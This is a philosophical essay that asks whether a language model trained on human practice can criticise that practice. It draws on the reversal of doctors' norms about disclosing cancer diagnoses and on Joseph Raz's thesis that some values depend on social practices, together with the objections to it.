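# Whether a system that learns values from human practice can criticise that practice

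## Practices, value concepts and three meanings of ratifying

A language model learns to produce text from a very large body of human writing, and its developers then adjust it using people's opinions of its answers. When someone asks it whether an act was fair or cruel, it relies almost entirely on what people have already said and done. Whether it can criticise the conduct it learned from, or can only endorse it, is partly a question about machine learning. It is also a question in moral philosophy, because some philosophers, notably Joseph Raz, hold that some values exist only if shared practices sustain them or once did. On that view, even a human critic seems to have no standard outside the practice by which to judge it, and a machine that knows the practice only second-hand seems even worse placed.

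Medicine offers a case in which a norm reversed within a working lifetime and researchers measured opinion on both sides of the change.

### Telling patients that they have cancer

In 1961 Donald Oken published a survey of physicians at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* gives the sample as 219 physicians, and the oncology website CancerNetwork reports that 90% of them preferred not to tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. In 1977 other researchers gave the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack, Plumer and colleagues, 1979) reported that 264 replied and that 97% of those preferred to tell.

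Because the two surveys used the same questionnaire, their figures are easier to compare than most survey results of the period. But they covered different doctors at different institutions, so differences of city, specialty or hospital culture could account for some of the gap. Only 38% of the second group answered, and doctors who favoured candour may have been more likely to reply. Even if all 435 who did not reply had preferred silence, though, about 37% of the staff would still have favoured telling, compared with at most 10% in Chicago. It is harder to get around the fact that both surveys asked doctors what they preferred and neither observed what they did at the bedside.

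Other surveys point the same way. Of some 440 Philadelphia physicians surveyed in 1953, 31% said they always told patients the details of the diagnosis, as did 16% of 5,000 physicians surveyed in 1960. Two decades later, the polling firm Louis Harris surveyed physicians and the public for the President's Commission, a United States government body on medical ethics. The commission's report, *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), found that 56% of physicians said they always discussed diagnosis and prognosis with the patient, and another 42% said they usually did. The public reported less candour, with 52% believing that their doctors always explained these things and 26% that they usually did. It is reasonable to conclude that the norm physicians professed reversed and that their conduct followed, though nobody measured well how far.

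The reversal was also incomplete. Only 13% of the physicians in the Harris survey would give a patient with advanced lung cancer a straight statistical prognosis, although 85% of the public wanted a realistic estimate if they had a cancer that usually kills within a year. The division between diagnosis and prognosis persists in some places. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a later study from an Islamic cultural context, found that 99.3% of healthcare providers supported telling patients that they had cancer, but only 6.7% supported telling them that the outlook was poor. Only 36.3% of patients there wanted a bad prognosis disclosed, so we should not assume that withholding it repeats the old mistake.

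### What the record of 1961 contained

Suppose someone had trained a system on everything written about medicine up to 1961 and nothing later. What could it have told a doctor who asked whether to conceal a diagnosis?

Most medical authorities favoured concealing the truth from patients. In *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World*, Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit (2023) trace this advice to Hippocrates, who told physicians to hide most things from the patient and warned that forecasts had made many patients worse. They also quote Oliver Holmes, who wrote in 1883 that a patient should get "only as much as is good for him". Doctors in the 1950s gave similar reasons. In *The Approach to the Cancer Patient and His Family*, an account by the New York radio station WNYC of its broadcasts for physicians, the surgeon Harold Sage asks whether the truth is necessary and says the answer depends on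 the patient's personality, education, beliefs, age and faith.

But the same record also contained a good deal of support for telling patients the truth. The nineteenth-century physician Worthington Hooker denied that the truth harmed patients, and thought lying to them was morally unacceptable in any case. In a study that Time reported in 1950, William Kelly and Stanley Friesen questioned 100 people with cancer, of whom 89 preferred to know. In surveys of the American public in 1948 and 1955, 63% and 64% thought that a person with cancer should be told. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* treats those figures as a sign that the public was about as reserved as the profession, which is a strange reading, since a clear majority favoured telling.

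A system with this material could therefore have reported the dominant opinion, the reasons for it, a dissenting tradition, and a conflict between what doctors assumed about patients and what patients wanted. It could have built an objection from this material, but it might not have done so, or might have given the objection no weight against so large a majority.

A longer record would not have been better in every way, because later writers misreported the findings. Novack and colleagues had measured what physicians preferred to do, but the President's Commission stated in a footnote that 97% of physicians "routinely disclosed" cancer diagnoses. Oken had studied physicians at one Chicago hospital, but *Talking to patients about cancer*, an article in the *BMJ*, described them as 90% of surgeons in the United States. A system that learns from text learns from descriptions of a practice, including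 their errors, and never directly from the practice.

### Practices, verdicts and standards

If most doctors in a hospital keep quiet about cancer, that on its own is only a regularity, meaning a pattern in what people do. Most of them may also come in by the same door, but a doctor who uses another one owes no explanation. A practice, as the term is used here, is a shared activity whose participants can perform it well or badly and hold one another to standards. Caring for the seriously ill is a practice, and concealment was a norm within it. Sage's broadcast shows this, because he was teaching other doctors how to judge which patients could bear the news, and a doctor who misjudged would have failed by his colleagues' standards.

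Someone who learns only the regularity can predict that the doctor will say nothing, but someone who has learned the practice can also recognise a doctor who keeps silent for the wrong reason, such as disliking awkward conversations.

A verdict within a practice is a judgement on a particular case, such as "it was right not to tell her". A standard is what makes the verdict correct or incorrect according to some value. Holmes gave the standard that the patient should have as much of the truth as does him good. It yields a verdict only when combined with a belief about what the truth does to people, and that belief can be false. By 1982 the President's Commission had found little documentation for the claim that informing patients endangers them more than silence does, and some strong evidence that information helps. For example, counselling before an operation reduced anxiety and complications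 afterwards. If the Commission was right, many of the verdicts doctors gave in 1961 were mistaken by the standard those doctors professed.

Hooker's complaint about lying is different. A lie that does the patient good may still wrong him, and no study of anxiety can settle whether it wrongs him. The Commission took a related position when it based informed consent on the patient's self-determination as well as his well-being. A critic who argues this way asks doctors to accept a standard they had neglected or ranked too low, and a doctor could agree about all the facts and still reject that standard.

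The surveys do not show which kind of change occurred. Novack and colleagues found that doctors in 1977, like those in 1961, gave clinical experience as the main source of their policy, although the two policies were opposite. They concluded that doctors still relied on emotion-laden personal conviction rather than properly designed studies. So the reversal is good evidence that a norm can change, but rather weak evidence that doctors changed this one because they had discovered an error.

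The words people used to argue about disclosure also matter. Philosophers call concepts such as good, bad, right and wrong thin, because someone who applies them evaluates an act while describing little of it. Thick concepts, such as cruel, tactful, selfish and courageous, combine evaluation with substantial description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a bad act can count as selfish only if the agent gives herself some priority over others. The term "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams, who observed in 1985 that the use of such concepts depends on how the world is and often gives people reasons to act.

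A doctor of 1961 could call it cruel to tell a frightened man that he was dying, and a doctor of 1977 could call it dishonest not to tell him, though both doctors had both words. What people counted as falling under a word could also change. Many of the Philadelphia physicians thought that a doctor should use some term other than "cancer", which is one idea of tact. The Commission also asked for tactful discussion, but it meant care in conveying the facts. Critics sometimes give up a concept altogether. Many people today will not call anything lewd or chaste, except in quotation marks, because they reject the sexual morality that the words normally convey. A critic can thus use a thick concept to dispute the verdicts people reach with it, or can object to the concept itself. A system that uses the word fluently may be able to do only one of these.

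### Three things that ratifying can mean

People often worry that a system that learns from human practice will merely ratify it. This can mean that the system repeats the participants' verdicts, answering a question about a particular patient as most of Oken's physicians would have. It can mean that the system applies the participants' standards and never revises them, whatever verdicts result. Or it can mean that people's use of the system makes existing norms harder to change. This last claim is about effects on hospitals, students and patients, so nobody can check it by reading the answers alone.

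A system can avoid ratifying a practice in one of these senses and still ratify it in another. A system that has learned Holmes's standard and read the evidence that candour seldom does harm will advise doctors to tell patients the truth, against the opinion of nine in ten of Oken's respondents. It doesn't repeat their verdicts, but if it can never ask whether a patient has a claim to the truth when the truth does him no good, it is applying their standard unrevised. A cruder system might have learned only that doctors tend to stay silent when the word "cancer" appears in a chart. It would repeat their verdicts without applying any standard, and would probably err on the first unusual patient.

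The effect of a system's answers on a norm can also differ from what the answers say about it. Oken's survey repeated physicians' verdicts in aggregate, and the *BMJ* article cites it as a landmark while arguing that doctors no longer have an excuse for silence. An accurate statement of what most people think can give reformers something to attack. Conversely, a system could decline to give any verdict on disclosure and refer each patient's question to the attending physician. In a hospital like Oken's, that would send the patient back to the person who had decided not to tell him, and might help to prolong concealment.

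### How a language model takes in human practice

Developers usually train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, again and again, over an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after its errors. Because the text includes verdicts, reasons, quarrels and confessions, a model that predicts it well has to pick up a great deal about how people evaluate things, minority opinions among them. Post-training then shapes which of the many possible answers the model tends to give. People may write demonstrations of good answers for the model to imitate. They may compare or rate answers, and developers commonly use such judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs and whose scores then guide the training of the first. Developers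 may also write down principles and have a model assess answers against them. (Some post-training uses tasks with answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, and these carry few value judgements.)

A model trained on the practice of 1961 would have learned something different by each of these routes. Its pretraining texts would have included Hooker's work as well as Holmes's. If Oken's physicians had then rated its answers, they would presumably have preferred concealment by about nine to one, whereas the patients whom Kelly and Friesen questioned would have strongly preferred disclosure. Written principles might have given no guidance, since the American Medical Association's professional code contained nothing about dealing honestly with patients until 1980, according to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*. The choice of judges and principles could therefore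 matter as much as the choice of texts, though in 1961 the people choosing them would have belonged to the same society as the doctors.

Can a system that draws both its materials and its judges from a practice find fault with that practice, or must it ratify the practice? A system could ratify a practice by repeating its verdicts, applying its standards without ever revising them, or making its norms harder to change.

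## Raz's thesis that some values exist only through practices

If a critic has no standard outside the practice she criticises, that is presumably because the values came from the practice. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a version of this idea in *The Practice of Value*, three lectures he gave at Berkeley in March 2001. Raz (2001) asks whether Protagoras's claim that man is the measure of all things is true of intrinsic value, the value things have apart from what they bring about. He sets aside instrumental value, such as that of food and shelter, which help people survive because of how the world works, whatever anyone thinks of them.

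### The special and the general thesis

Raz's special social dependence thesis is that "some values exist only if there are (or were) social practices sustaining them". His general social dependence thesis is that, with some exceptions, all values depend on social practices, either because the special thesis applies to them or because they depend on values to which it applies.

Raz's most frequent example is opera. He claims that excellence in opera did not exist before there were operas, even as a standard that nobody had yet met. This is stronger than the uncontroversial claim that nobody could conduct an opera well before there were operas. Raz admits that both his theses are vague as they stand, because he doesn't specify which values each one covers. They also depend heavily on what it means for a practice to sustain a value.

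### What makes a practice a sustaining one

On Raz's definition, a population has a sustaining practice for a value if its members behave roughly as they would if they were aware of that value, and do so because they believe, and openly avow, that behaving this way is worthwhile. They can be wrong about why it is worthwhile. Suppose villagers sing together every week, with great care for harmony, because they falsely believe that it protects the harvest. They can still sustain the value of choral singing, because they behave much as lovers of choral music would and think the singing is worth doing. A crowd whose shouts happened to form chords could not, because the chords would not result from a belief that making them was worthwhile.

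One might object that people sustain a value only if that value is their reason for acting. Raz replies that he is defining "sustaining" for a theoretical purpose rather than analysing an ordinary notion, since we have only the vaguest grasp of what sustaining a value means. He gives three reasons for defining it so loosely.

A stricter definition would need a test of how well people must understand a value before their conduct counts as sustaining it, and Raz sees no reason to expect them to understand it well. Participants know what their practice requires but may poorly understand what justifies it. The doctors who listened to Harold Sage's broadcasts could have learned when to keep quiet without being able to explain well why caring for the dying matters.

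Raz also wants to allow for very general values, which people put into practice through more specific ones. For example, a country may show its respect for freedom by keeping to the rule of law, and Raz thinks it can sustain a general value in this way even if its people lack the concept of that value. His last reason is that values are open to reinterpretation. If a value had to match its practice closely, the practice would rule out too many of the ways people might later understand it.

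This looseness often makes it unclear which value a practice sustains. The villagers' singing might sustain musical excellence, fellowship, or both. Raz accepts this, saying that going to operas, studying at music school, listening to recordings and writing reviews all help to sustain a set of connected values, and that we may be unable to assign a separate practice to each. He also thinks we can pick out a sustaining practice only by referring to the value it sustains, so an observer who recorded only people's movements could not find one.

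When Raz gave the lectures, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of practices in *The Concept of Law* (1961) was already influential. Hart held that a group has a social rule when most members behave in a certain way and treat that behaviour as a standard, criticising people who depart from it and regarding the criticism as justified. For example, men who bare their heads in church have a rule in this sense if they would reproach a man who kept his hat on. Raz notes that Hart's model suits a practice like giving a tenth of one's earnings to charity every year, but not beauty. Almost any action can express an appreciation of beauty in some circumstances, so there is no single kind of act for people to perform and approve. For Raz, people sustain beauty mainly by sustaining more specific values in which beauty plays a part. A rule of Hart's kind also lapses when people stop following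 it, whereas Raz thinks a value can outlive its practice.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) is closer to Raz in subject. MacIntyre distinguished goods internal to a practice from goods external to it, using the example of a child who learns chess because an adult rewards her with sweets. She could get the sweets by cheating or by doing something else, but she can get the particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess offers only by playing chess or a similar game. Raz's cultural values resemble these internal goods. However, MacIntyre held that people without experience of a practice are not competent to judge its internal goods, while Raz allows outsiders more ways to come to know a value.

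### Why a value can outlive its practice

The words "or were" in the special thesis allow a value to outlast the practices that created it. Greek tragedy grew out of practices that disappeared long ago. Raz says that neither the plays nor their distinctive forms of excellence existed before those practices, but both exist now. A value can survive among a few devotees, or people can forget it and rediscover it later. They can even come to know it from records alone. Once a value exists, it also applies without restriction, so we can ask whether a play from any place or period is a good tragedy.

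Raz defends this asymmetry on two grounds. First, it fits how we already think about cultural values, since few people would say that Sophocles' plays lost their merit when his audience died. Second, the reasons for believing in social dependence do not require a practice to continue, because a defunct practice can explain how a value arose, and how we know of it, as well as a living one can. Raz is less clear about how a value might end. He says that a value need never be lost again "except accidentally", presumably meaning accidents such as the destruction of every record.

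In the third lecture, Raz adds that much evaluative knowledge is implicit and that passing it on depends on personal contact. He contrasts John, who knows the bus timetable perfectly and could state everything he relies on, with Jane, who is a good judge of wine. Jane weighs many factors that bear on one another. Even if she could partly explain each of her choices, she could not write out a procedure that would yield them all. So although written records can preserve a value, a person or system that knows a practice only through them may miss some of the skill of judging by that value.

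### The arguments from valuers, knowledge and opera

Raz mentions four considerations in favour of social dependence. The thesis may explain how values can exist and how we can know about them, it accounts for the common belief that values would be pointless without anyone to appreciate them, and it fits the structure of our evaluative thinking. He regards the last as the most important.

Values might need valuers, meaning beings who can appreciate value and respond to it. If nobody ever eats a good fruit or reads a good novel, its goodness remains in some sense unfulfilled. A thing's value also normally makes no difference to the world until someone recognises it. Even a person who destroys a painting out of spite has recognised its value. Raz infers that there is no point in valuable objects without valuers, and then that if there is no point in anything having values, there is no point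 in the values themselves existing.

As Raz himself says, this argument only partly establishes that values depend on social practices. A mountain may be sublime whether or not any society exists. People may need concepts from their culture to appreciate it, but that makes social practices necessary for access to the value, not for its existence. And the argument shows at most that values would be pointless without valuers, in which case the values could still exist.

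The argument from opera is meant to close this gap. Opera arose in an identifiable period through fairly complex social practices. To understand what an opera is, one must understand part of what makes an opera good, in particular that it should combine words and music so that each enriches the meaning of the whole. If that standard is part of what opera is, the people who created the form also created the standard, and the excellence depends on their practices just as the form does.

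Someone could accept all of this history and still think that the standard always existed, as many people think numbers do, and that early composers were only the first to write by it. Raz responds by asking whether the excellence of Jewish humour could have existed before the Jewish people, and whether it makes sense to say that Haydn discovered a previously unnoticed excellence when he transformed the string quartet. These examples show that we don't ordinarily speak this way, but not that it would be false to do so. Raz describes his line of thought as "still obscure", although he finds it almost compelling.

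Raz supplies the missing premise later, when he discusses the limits of the thesis. He says that a value exists only if it is possible for something to have it. Cultural values are those that people can usually bring about only if they know something of the value, or of one close to it, and act for its sake. People could not have this knowledge without a practice, so a cultural value cannot exist before its practice. The argument is fairly strong if we accept the premise about possibility. Without it, Raz has shown only that nobody could have achieved operatic excellence before there was opera.

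Friendship is a harder case than opera, because it may seem to require only that two people have the right feelings for one another and are willing to act on them. Raz replies that society shapes both the feelings and the actions that count as expressing them. He also points out that some friendships are so bad that they are not friendships at all, which suggests that the concept includes a standard of success. His example, though, is intimate friendship of the kind that people associate with certain ideals of marriage. He concedes in the second lecture that social dependence looks less appealing the more general a value is, and friendship in general, which covers any stable relationship between two people that is not wholly instrumental, is a much more general value than opera.

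Raz develops the claim about knowledge more fully in *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, a companion book he published the same year. There he answers a familiar sceptical argument that people's opinions about value cannot amount to knowledge. According to this argument, the opinions tend to follow the practices of a person's society, so they respond to those practices and not to any values. Raz replies that if some values depend on social practices, an opinion can be sensitive to those values because it is sensitive to the practices.

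In a review of *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Edward Harcourt calls one version of this argument highly ingenious but notes that Raz seems to run it in two directions. Sometimes Raz starts from the claim that we have evaluative knowledge, for which Harcourt finds no argument in the book, and concludes that values are socially dependent. At other times Raz starts from social dependence and concludes that evaluative knowledge is possible. The second version cannot prove social dependence, because it assumes it. It might still lend the thesis some support, since a hypothesis gains a little support when it explains something we already believed.

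### Judging things by their kind

Raz says that values apply everywhere, even though different societies admire very different things. To reconcile the two, he relies on a two-step pattern that he finds throughout our evaluative thinking. We first ask whether something is good of its kind, such as a good apple, party or lecture, and the kind determines how we judge it. If it is a good lecture, we then conclude that the lecturer's activity was good, without further qualification.

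In Raz's terms, the verdict that something is good can be unrestricted even though its ground is relative to a kind. A feature that makes a Byzantine church excellent might spoil a Decorated Gothic one, but we can call both churches excellent buildings without contradicting ourselves, because we judge each by the standard of its own kind. Raz extends the point to criminal justice. An adversarial system, in which two sides contest the case, is good partly because of features that would count against a prosecutorial system, yet each may be a good way of doing justice and neither need be better than the other.

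An object need not belong squarely to one kind. Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* lies between a novel and a documentary, and readers judge it by asking whether its departures from the standards of both improve it. Other works treat a kind ironically, or invite the audience to alternate between seeing them as one kind of thing and as another. Raz does not think that all evaluation depends on kinds, since a superb novel may still be immoral because it encourages violence. His account also concerns only kinds of goods, so a flawless swindle does not become a good thing by being good as a swindle.

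The special thesis holds only if these specific kinds have values of their own. A sceptic could say that romantic comedies and psychological thrillers are good for the same general reasons, because they are entertaining, insightful or beautiful to watch. Romantic comedy would then have no distinct value for a practice to create. Raz replies that a romantic comedy is good partly because of the special way it combines qualities such as optimism, generosity about people and a good plot. A domestic drama might have the same qualities but combine them differently. So a practice can create a new value without creating any of the qualities that make it up, which is a more modest claim than "practices create values" might suggest.

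### Values that do not need a practice to exist

Raz exempts four classes of value from the special thesis, because it is possible for things to have these values without a sustaining practice:

- Pure pleasures of sensation and perception. Many cultural pleasures grow out of them, but a pleasant sensation is good without any help from a culture.
- The beauty of natural things, such as sunsets. People may need a culture in order to appreciate a sunset fully, but the sunset does not need one in order to be beautiful.
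- Many of the values that enable people to pursue other values. Freedom is Raz's main example, since people can be free even if nobody realises that they are.
- The value of people, and of any other valuers who are valuable in themselves.

Many moral values fall into the last two classes. Justice is a mixed case, because it can be part of the value of a relationship that depends on practices, but the condition of not being treated unjustly does not depend on them. At the hospital where Donald Oken surveyed physicians, a doctor's skill at breaking bad news would presumably have been a cultural value, and a practice would have had to develop before anyone could excel at it. On Raz's classification, the patient's freedom to decide how to spend his last months would not have depended on any practice.

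The exempt values can still depend on practices for their point. Raz notes that "depend" in the general thesis is ambiguous, since one value may depend on another for its existence or only for its point, and he thinks the claim about point is more significant. The point of freedom is that it lets people pursue worthwhile things, and many of these, such as friendships, professions and arts, exist only because of practices. A person's capacity to appreciate value would likewise have no point if there were nothing of value to appreciate. Only pure sensual pleasure and natural beauty depend on practices in neither way.

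Raz says that freedom and the value of persons are only partly subject to the general thesis, because some of the things that free people can enjoy do not depend on practices. He holds that the values on which people can build a life depend directly or indirectly on social practices. Being a doctor or a teacher can help to give a life meaning, but merely not being a murderer cannot. This seems right about meaning, but it does not imply that the prohibition on murder matters less or varies with custom.

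### How the thesis differs from relativism and conventionalism

Local relativism is the sensible idea behind the advice to do in Rome as the Romans do. If visitors ought to take off their shoes where their hosts expect it, the reason is a principle that holds everywhere, perhaps that one should not needlessly offend one's hosts. Custom determines what that principle requires in a given house. Raz accepts some local relativism and says that anyone can. But local relativism is about how a standard applies in different places, whereas the special thesis is about what has to happen before certain standards exist.

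Radical relativists hold that every standard of value is valid only where people practise it, or subject to some similar social condition. On that view, Greek tragedy would have stopped being excellent when the practices that produced it ended, but Raz thinks it did not. He also repeats the familiar objection that radical relativism contradicts itself. If its claim is true in every society, then at least one standard is not relative, and if it is true only in some, then it is false that all standards must be relative. Some relativists avoid the contradiction by treating all truth as truth from a perspective, but they then have to reinterpret what people mean when they disagree about values, and Raz regards this as a last resort.

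Conventionalism is a claim about reasons, since a conventional good is valuable at least partly because many people value it. Flowers are a suitable birthday present because other people think them suitable, and if everyone came to regard them as an insult, that reason would vanish. But other people's admiration is no part of the reason lilies are beautiful, even if we would never have admired them without a culture that taught us to. Raz thinks the same is true of opera. A historian can explain why the practice arose when it did, but an explanation of why operatic excellence is worth anything must refer to music, words and drama, not to the size of the audience. Raz therefore denies that his thesis obliges anyone to approve of existing practices, since a practice may be necessary for a value without being enough to make anything valuable.

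### Objections to the thesis

The lectures later appeared with commentaries in *The Practice of Value* (2005), which includes Christine Korsgaard's essay on humanity as the source of value, Robert Pippin's *The Conditions of Value*, and Bernard Williams's *Relativism, History, and the Existence of Values*. Hanoch Sheinman also discussed the thesis in a review article, *Raz on the Social Dependence of Values* (2006).

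Korsgaard (2003), in *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, observes that the word "value" can refer to valuable objects, such as operas and flowers, or to properties that count in an object's favour, such as inventiveness and symmetry in architecture. The special thesis is trivial for objects such as operas, which could not exist without the practices of opera. It is doubtful for properties such as symmetry, because it is hard to see why symmetry should need a practice in order to be a merit. Raz's account of mixed values offers a reply to this doubt. The excellence of romantic comedy is a standard for combining simple properties like optimism, rather than a film or one of those properties, and such a standard could plausibly have a history even if the properties do not.

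Korsgaard concludes that humanity is the ultimate source of value, drawing on Kant's view that humanity is characterised by the power to set ends. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) re-examines the reading of Kant behind her earlier work, on which our ends have value only because we have the power of rational choice, so that power is unconditionally valuable. Raz agrees that the value of persons needs no sustaining practice, but he thinks valuers are special because they can engage with values, an ability that would be pointless if there were no values. Both could say that opera would be nothing without people, but they differ over whether people give it value by choosing it or respond to a value that its merits already explain.

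In *The Practice of Value – Reply*, Raz (2007) called the criticisms hard-hitting and his lectures a first attempt at a subject he hoped to explore further. He organised the reply by theme, covering method, ontology, relativism, genre and pluralism, and did not try to answer every point.

Harcourt's most precise objection concerns whether a value can be both socially dependent and universal. In the companion book, Raz says that a value is universal only if things could in principle have it at any place and any time. Harcourt's example is English-language films in the style of Bollywood. It seems that nothing could have had some of their distinctive merits before the social conditions for such hybrids existed. Raz answers that those conditions could have arisen at any time, so films could have had these merits at any time. Harcourt objects that this does not follow. A woman who has never touched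 a piano could have learned to play by now, but that does not mean she can play now.

Raz appears to need a strict sense of possibility when he argues that values depend on practices and a very loose one when he argues that they are universal. In the loose sense, which he might say he intends, whatever could have become possible already counts as possible, so operatic excellence was possible in ancient Egypt. But his argument for the special thesis assumed that it was not, because no practice yet existed to make it possible.

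Raz's argument in the lectures can probably survive this objection. It requires only that a value, once it exists, applies to everything, not that it was available in every century. Harcourt himself thinks Raz could give up the stronger condition without much loss. Raz's opponent here is the particularist, who denies that a property which makes one thing good must count in favour of everything that has it. The merits of an Anglophone Bollywood film could count in favour of every film that has them, even if no film could have had them in 1920.

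## Whether dependence on practice rules out criticism of practice

The standards of opera may exist only because people made and attended operas, but according to Raz, it does not follow that those people must be the final judges of which operas are good. He notes that people sometimes take social dependence to be a conservative thesis, because it derives the values by which we judge how things are from how things are. He calls this inference a non sequitur.

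### The argument in six steps

Applied to a machine, the inference runs as follows:

1. Concepts of cultural values, such as operatic excellence or tact, exist only because a practice sustains them.
2. Whatever sustains a concept settles what the concept correctly applies to.
3. What sustains the concept is what participants in the practice do and approve.
4. So nobody can correctly use the concept against the participants' settled verdicts.
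5. A system trained on the record of the practice has no other evaluative concepts.
6. So the system can only endorse the norms already in force.

Suppose a doctor in 1961 calls it tactless to keep a dying patient guessing, and nine in ten of her colleagues disagree. If steps 1 to 3 are true, her colleagues' agreement settles what counts as tact. She is then wrong, much as a chess player would be wrong to say that a bishop can move like a rook. A machine that had learned about tact only from doctors like these could not correctly criticise their practice either.

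Step 4 follows from the three steps before it, but step 6 does not follow from steps 4 and 5. Even if it were always incorrect to use the concept against the participants, a system could still do so, because people misapply concepts every day. A system could also decline to give a verdict, or point out that the doctors contradict one another or have their facts wrong, which requires logic and evidence but no further evaluative concepts. One could repair the argument by assuming that the system always applies its concepts correctly and always gives a verdict. But this would show only that the system repeats the participants' verdicts, not that people's use of the system makes the norms harder to change.

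Raz could accept something close to step 1. His special thesis is about values, not concepts, but he thinks a cultural value and its concept depend on each other, because nobody can have the concept without some implicit grasp of the standard. But because a value can outlive its practice, the practice being criticised need not be the one that created the value. A playwright could criticise the theatre of her own day by the standards of Greek tragedy.

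### Whether a practice settles what its concepts apply to

Raz first argues, against step 2, that a sustaining practice is necessary for a cultural value but not sufficient. Gentlemen who fought duels, for example, had detailed rules, criticised one another for breaking them, and openly held that an insult was worth fighting over. If such a practice were sufficient, defending one's honour in a duel would have been a real good. On Raz's view, it may have been worthless or evil, whatever the duellists thought. A critic judging it can use every concept, piece of information and form of argument she has, and the special thesis does not privilege any group's opinion.

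This reply shows that a practice can exist without being good, but step 2 is about what a concept covers. Someone could agree that duelling created no real value and still hold that opera created some, and that opera-lovers settle which operas have it. That person could then criticise the duellists but not the opera-lovers.

Raz's distinction between a condition for a value's existence and a reason something is valuable does more to answer this. In his third lecture, he uses it to discuss disagreements about whether a cultural value applies to a particular work. Both sides give evaluative reasons, and neither appeals to the practice. People who argue about an opera don't accept a count of the audience's opinions as a way of finding out who is right, though such a count would settle the dispute if the participants' agreement determined what the concept covers.

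The same lecture contains the best support for step 2. Raz considers the theory that every vague concept has a precise boundary that we cannot see, so a hidden fact always settles whether the concept applies. He rejects this theory for cultural values because the practice that sustains a value sets the standard that defines it. Where the practice is vague, there is no hidden fact to discover. This view is hard to reconcile with his statement in the second lecture that social dependence generally makes no difference to whether a claim about value is sound.

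The two statements are compatible if a practice sets a standard loosely and leaves many verdicts open. Raz thinks that people who argue about novels usually agree that imagination makes a novel better, but disagree about how much it matters or how it combines with other merits. He adds that a "statistical headcount" of people's behaviour can't establish what a concept covers. The concept is a theoretical construct based on that behaviour, so most participants could be wrong about a case.

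How much a critic can achieve therefore depends on what she disputes. If participants have misapplied a standard they share, she can show that they are wrong. Raz thinks that when the practice leaves a matter open, incompatible accounts of a value can both be right, as two pianists can give different but equally good interpretations of a Schubert sonata, so she may be right without the participants being wrong. But if she says that loyalty counts for nothing in a friendship, she has rejected something that everyone else treats as part of the value. She would presumably have to use other concepts to argue that friendship of this kind isn't worth having.

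Raz warns against using the idea that things should be judged by their kind to protect existing practices. A defender can always say that an institution is good of its kind, but Raz distinguishes respect for valuable diversity from conservative opposition to sensible reform. He says that one system of criminal justice can sometimes repair its faults by borrowing from another built on incompatible principles. He does concede to conservatism that if an arrangement is valuable, people's having become used to it is a good reason not to disturb it. This favours the existing arrangement over equally good alternatives, but it doesn't justify keeping a bad one.

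### Whether participants' approval does the settling

Step 3 is partly right, because Raz's definition of a sustaining practice requires approval as well as conduct. But participants can be mistaken about which value they are sustaining, so their approval can hardly determine everything the value covers.

Raz also points out that practices sustain bads as well as goods. The practices that created friendship and its forms of excellence also created forms of betrayal, abuse and exploitation. People who learn the practice therefore learn concepts for criticism as well as praise. By itself this doesn't refute step 3, because someone defending that step can say that participants also settle what counts as betrayal. Raz himself asks whether goods and bads have their character because participants take them to have it, and he answers "Not quite".

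Raz thinks the worry depends on a hopeless procedure: identifying the practice in value-free terms, by recording what people do and approve, and then working out the value from that record. Such a record of a hospital visit might show that a doctor entered a room, spoke for four minutes, avoided the word "cancer", and received a colleague's approval. Nobody can tell from this whether the doctor was being tactful or evasive without using evaluative concepts. Raz argues that even a complete value-free list of the things an evaluative concept covers would not explain why they belong together, or what would belong with them if the world were different.

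This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to reduce values to behaviour, but a defender of step 3 need not hope for that. He could describe the practice in evaluative terms from the start and still say that tact is whatever experienced doctors judge to be tactful. The claim that practices cannot be identified in value-free terms does little to refute this position. The better reply is that the doctors give reasons for calling something tactful, and those reasons may be bad.

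Another problem is whose approval counts. *Action as Co-Production* (Táíwò 2025) discusses people who contribute to a practice although others don't regard them as full members of the community. It draws on the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that restricting full personhood to whites was the norm in the modern world, not an unfortunate exception. In a slaveholding society, the verdict that slavery was acceptable looks settled only if one leaves out the enslaved people. The disagreement between doctors and patients about disclosing cancer is a milder example. If patients are participants in caring for the sick, there was no settled verdict. Applying step 3 therefore requires first deciding who the participants are, which is already partly a judgement about who matters.

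### Whether the critic's concepts are compromised by their origin

A defender of the argument can give up the claim that each practice is immune from criticism and claim instead that practice as a whole is immune. Raz tells the critic to use all the concepts she has, but she got all of them from some practice. Even her concept of freedom, a value that needs no practice to exist, came from people who taught her to use the word. She can therefore use one part of what she inherited to criticise another, but it seems she can never criticise the whole. A system trained on human writing would be in the same position.

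One reply is that the origin of a concept does not determine its content. A factory that makes tape measures can use one to discover that its own doors are too narrow. Someone who learned the word "cruel" from people talking about the treatment of horses can apply it to the treatment of prisoners, even if her teachers never did so and would dislike it.

This reply is right about verdicts, but it needs two qualifications. First, on Raz's own account, a practice partly fixes the standard of the value it creates, so a value's origin has some influence on its content. Second, if every tape the factory makes is short by the same amount, comparing one tape with another won't reveal the error. For most of its history, slavery seemed natural and inevitable to most people in the societies that practised it, and widespread challenges to that consensus began only towards the end of the eighteenth century.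 People had concepts of cruelty and injustice long before then and could have used them to condemn slavery, but most did not.

The history of slavery therefore counts against the claim that inherited concepts cannot correctly be used for radical criticism, but it supports the weaker claim that people are often slow to use them for it. Raz accepts something like the weaker claim. He says that deficiencies in our concepts, information or powers of argument may blind us to some goods or lead us to accept some evils, and that this would be so on any theory. He seems to be right that this difficulty is not a consequence of social dependence, since someone who believes that values are eternal still has to learn about them from other people.

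Another reply is that the worth of persons is exempt from the special thesis, so steps 1 to 4 don't apply to it, and a society that unanimously denied the worth of some of its members would be mistaken. Raz states the exemption as a claim about who has value in themselves, so it bears directly on the outlook that Mills summed up as "All persons are equal, but only white males are persons" (quoted by Táíwò). People with that outlook applied a principle of equality to too few people, and their agreement about who counted as a person did not make them right.

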